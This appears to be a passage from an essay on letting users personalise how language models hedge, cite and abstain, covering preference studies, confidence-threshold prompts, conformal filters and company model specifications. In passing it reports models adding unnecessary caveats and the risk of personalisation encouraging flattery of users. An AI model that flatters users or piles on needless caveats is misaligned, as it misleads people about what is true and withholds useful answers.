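If these are true, better hedges or filters would improve the default but still fail many users.

There is good evidence that users differ in what they value in a response. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous responses to their own prompt. Accuracy, as judged by a language model, had the largest effect on votes. But the estimates imply that 16% of users gave it no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. The average user slightly disliked tentative hedging, but an estimated 37%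 or so preferred responses that had it.

The estimates are rough. Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as independent, so some of the apparent differences between people may be one person's changing preferences. In addition, someone who can't recognise a wrong answer will seem not to care about accuracy, even if they do.

Research on science news also suggests that people differ in how much they want to hear about uncertainty. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect. But readers who scored high on a scale measuring this preference trusted scientists more when a story disclosed uncertainty, while low scorers found the story less credible when an outside scientist raised the doubt.

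The best evidence on free-text requests comes from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which tested Kalai and colleagues' idea of stating a confidence threshold in the prompt. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often they abstained, on average, with different wordings. Every row used a 75% threshold except the one with no threshold.

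| Instruction | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 20% |
| Rule expressed as penalty points | 24% |
| First paraphrase | 35% |
| Second paraphrase | 10% |
| Original rule with a request to be brief | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

With the last wording, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. With the original rule, the share of questions the models declined fell by 5.5 percentage points at the higher threshold, when a user would want it to rise. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one.

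These are small models. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored better by declining every question.

Requests about style may work better. Fradkin and colleagues added a description of a simulated user's tastes to the prompt. They predicted, from estimated preferences rather than new votes, that the user would prefer the new response to the ordinary one 68% of the time. A model can easily check whether its answer is short or contains a table, but to follow a 95% threshold it has to estimate its own chance of being right and then apply the rule.

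### Company documents and product settings

Clark and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents and product features from early 2025 to assess the defaults. OpenAI's guide to model behaviour mentioned all ten challenges but gave few details on verifying citations. Anthropic's documents discussed sycophancy, refusals and invented citations, but had little on hedging or the range of viewpoints. Both companies let users save free-text instructions, but neither offered a specific control for uncertainty, citations or balance, or a way to check whether the model had applied a preference.

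Both companies have since published more detailed guidance. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that, as a rule of thumb, the model should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, influence what the user does. The greater the doubt and the possible harm, the more explicit the model should be. By default it should use everyday phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. This is a guideline, the type of instruction users can override most easily.

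OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't determine when a model should decline to answer, because it doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Someone who will act on an answer that is 60% likely to be right and someone who needs 95% could both accept the ranking but want the model to decline different questions.

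OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The product settings have changed less in this respect. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a menu where ChatGPT users can choose a base style and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use, but they mention no setting for how readily the model should hedge or decline. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats. This probably pleased people who had asked for fewer disclaimers, but it changed the default for everyone.

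The nearest thing to an accuracy setting is the choice of how long a model thinks before it answers, but it is hard for users to check that they are getting the level they chose. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the Extended thinking level for GPT-5.2 while shortening other levels on purpose. People who chose Extended got less thinking time than before until OpenAI restored the old level on February 4.

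*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), now Anthropic's main document, sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models and plays a central part in training them. Its standards of honesty include being calibrated, according to thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. This addresses part of what was missing in 2025, but a company's commitment to calibration doesn't let users choose a threshold.

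Researchers can check whether models follow such documents. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies, with language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on an earlier constitution for Claude, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests, released in March 2026. These tests measure how well a model follows its developer's rules across many prompts, but a particular user can't tell from them whether the model followed their instructions.

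### Whether one probability can serve every user

A calibrated probability for every answer may be a simpler solution than a profile for each user. Users could apply their own thresholds, and the developer wouldn't need to know anything about them.

Suppose a quiz player will use any answer with at least a 60% chance of being right, while an editor needs 95% before printing a fact. Both ask a model the same 100 short questions, and its confidence is calibrated.

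| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 65% | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 6 |

If they see the percentages, both users get what they wanted. The quiz player uses 90 answers, of which 78 are right, and the editor uses 50, of which 49 are right.

Now suppose the quiz player and the editor see no percentages, and the developer applies a conformal filter with a 10% error rate, calibrated on 100 past questions with the same mix. The threshold is the 91st of the recorded values, which is 65%, so the software deletes every answer at or below that level. It shows 70 answers, five of them wrong. The quiz player loses 20 answers worth using, including 13 right ones. The editor sees 70 answers, 93% of them right, but can't tell which 50 are safe to print, and so strictly shouldn't print any without checking.

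Hedges without numbers cause different problems. Suppose the model states the top 70 answers flatly and begins the other 30 with "I think". The editor is no better off than with the filter. The quiz player can see all the answers but has to guess how often the ones marked "I think" are right. A player who takes the phrase to mean 63%, the average in earlier surveys, will use all 30, including the ten with only a 40% chance. A player who knew the true figure for the group, 57%, would reject all 30, including the 20 worth using.

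In this example, percentages serve both users better than the filter or the hedges do, so the objection is right about error tolerance. But the percentages also have to separate good answers from bad ones. If all 100 answers had the same calibrated 82%, the quiz player would use every answer and the editor would use none. The percentages also have to be calibrated for the questions each user asks, which is hard to ensure with current models.

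The user then has to see the percentage and apply a threshold to it. OpenAI's default is not to give a percentage, and people interviewed by Warren and colleagues disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. A filter spares users this work and needs no calibrated percentages, but the developer then chooses the error rate for them.

### Turning the error rate into a setting

A developer could let users choose the error rate of a conformal filter. This would need no new labels, because the same sorted list provides a threshold for every error rate that the calibration set is large enough to support.

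The setting is hard to explain. If the editor in the example chooses a 5% error rate, the threshold rises to 80% and the software shows only the 50 answers with 98% confidence. The quiz player, who acts at 60%, might choose a 40% error rate, but the software would then show every answer, including the ten with 40% confidence. To see only the 90 answers that meet the 60% threshold, the player would need an error rate between about 13% and 18%. The conformal error rate is an average over all questions and counts a blank as correct, whereas the player's threshold applies to each answer.

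An editor who asks mostly about obscure topics could also see an error rate above 5%. The user has to choose the rate before seeing the result, because someone who relaxes the setting until a particular claim appears can't rely on the rate shown at that point.

Another option is to let users set a minimum confidence for each answer and have software outside the model apply it. When Moon did this with recalibrated confidence scores, the models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Unlike the prompts, the setting had the intended effect. But when Moon calibrated the scores on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, the results at 75% were worse than declining every question.

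Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a second component to judge answers from Qwen3-14B and show only those above a requested threshold, which they set at 65% and 85%. On TriviaQA, the component showed answers to 30.9% of the questions on average, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the model's own recalibrated confidence. The share of wrong answers among those shown fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a set of search queries, however, the component scored worse than always declining to answer. A threshold setting therefore seems feasible where the developer has labelled questions similar to the user's, but a general chatbot receives many other kinds.

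A threshold setting is also less likely than other forms of personalisation to encourage flattery, because it changes which answers the user sees but not the model's estimate of whether they are true. The ranking of responses in Clark and colleagues' profile could encourage flattery, since a user could rank a false answer they like above a true one they don't. Clark and colleagues recognise this risk and write that preferences should not override everything else.

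Fradkin and colleagues found that matching people's tastes can reduce accuracy. When they simulated choosing the best response for each user from ten models, the chosen models had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for the best single model. This is a reason to let users adjust thresholds, sources and level of detail, but not the facts, though it isn't evidence of flattery.

### Needs that a probability does not meet

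Even a perfectly calibrated percentage doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Knowing the cause would help the user decide whether to look for a newer source if the model's information is old, rephrase the question if it is ambiguous, or perhaps wait if the answer depends on a future event. OpenAI's guidance addresses this better than any confidence score by suggesting phrases such as "If my information is up to date". But a model can only use such phrases well if it can identify the cause of its uncertainty, and methods for separating missing knowledge from ambiguity have done poorly in tests.

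Users also need to know what to check next. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that marking the uncertain parts of a long response still leaves the user to decide which parts matter and what to do about them. Suppose a biography gives a birthplace with 60% confidence and a current employer with 85%. Someone planning to contact the person at work should check the employer first, even though the birthplace is more doubtful. The percentages can't show this because they don't depend on what the user plans to do. A filter might delete both claims, and the user wouldn't know there was anything to check.

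Citations can help only if the cited sources exist, are reliable and support the claim. Clark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues in which even random citations increased people's trust. A label that shows only that an answer has sources could therefore make overreliance worse.

Users also need to be told when experts disagree. A stated confidence of 60% could reflect either the model's uncertainty about the evidence or a split among specialists. If specialists are split, the claim "Most specialists accept this theory, but a large minority reject it" may be almost certainly true and need no hedge. A conformal filter can keep that sentence if the model writes it. But if the model states only the majority view, whether the filter keeps it depends on how the labellers treated contested claims. Clark and colleagues want models to convey how much support each position has,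 so that readers don't mistake a fringe view for an equal rival.

Finally, users need proof that the system applied their preferences. Suppose the editor sets the error rate to 5% and checks 20 answers. A system that worked properly would make one error on average, but if the true error rate were 10%, there would still be a 39% chance of finding no more than one. Clark and colleagues propose an interface with structured controls and notes that show how each preference changed the response, but they haven't built or tested it. A note written by the model could also be wrong. An auditor could do better by asking the model the same questions at several settings, as Moon did. The auditor would then check whether the model answers fewer questions as the threshold rises and whether the answers it still gives meet the chosen standard.
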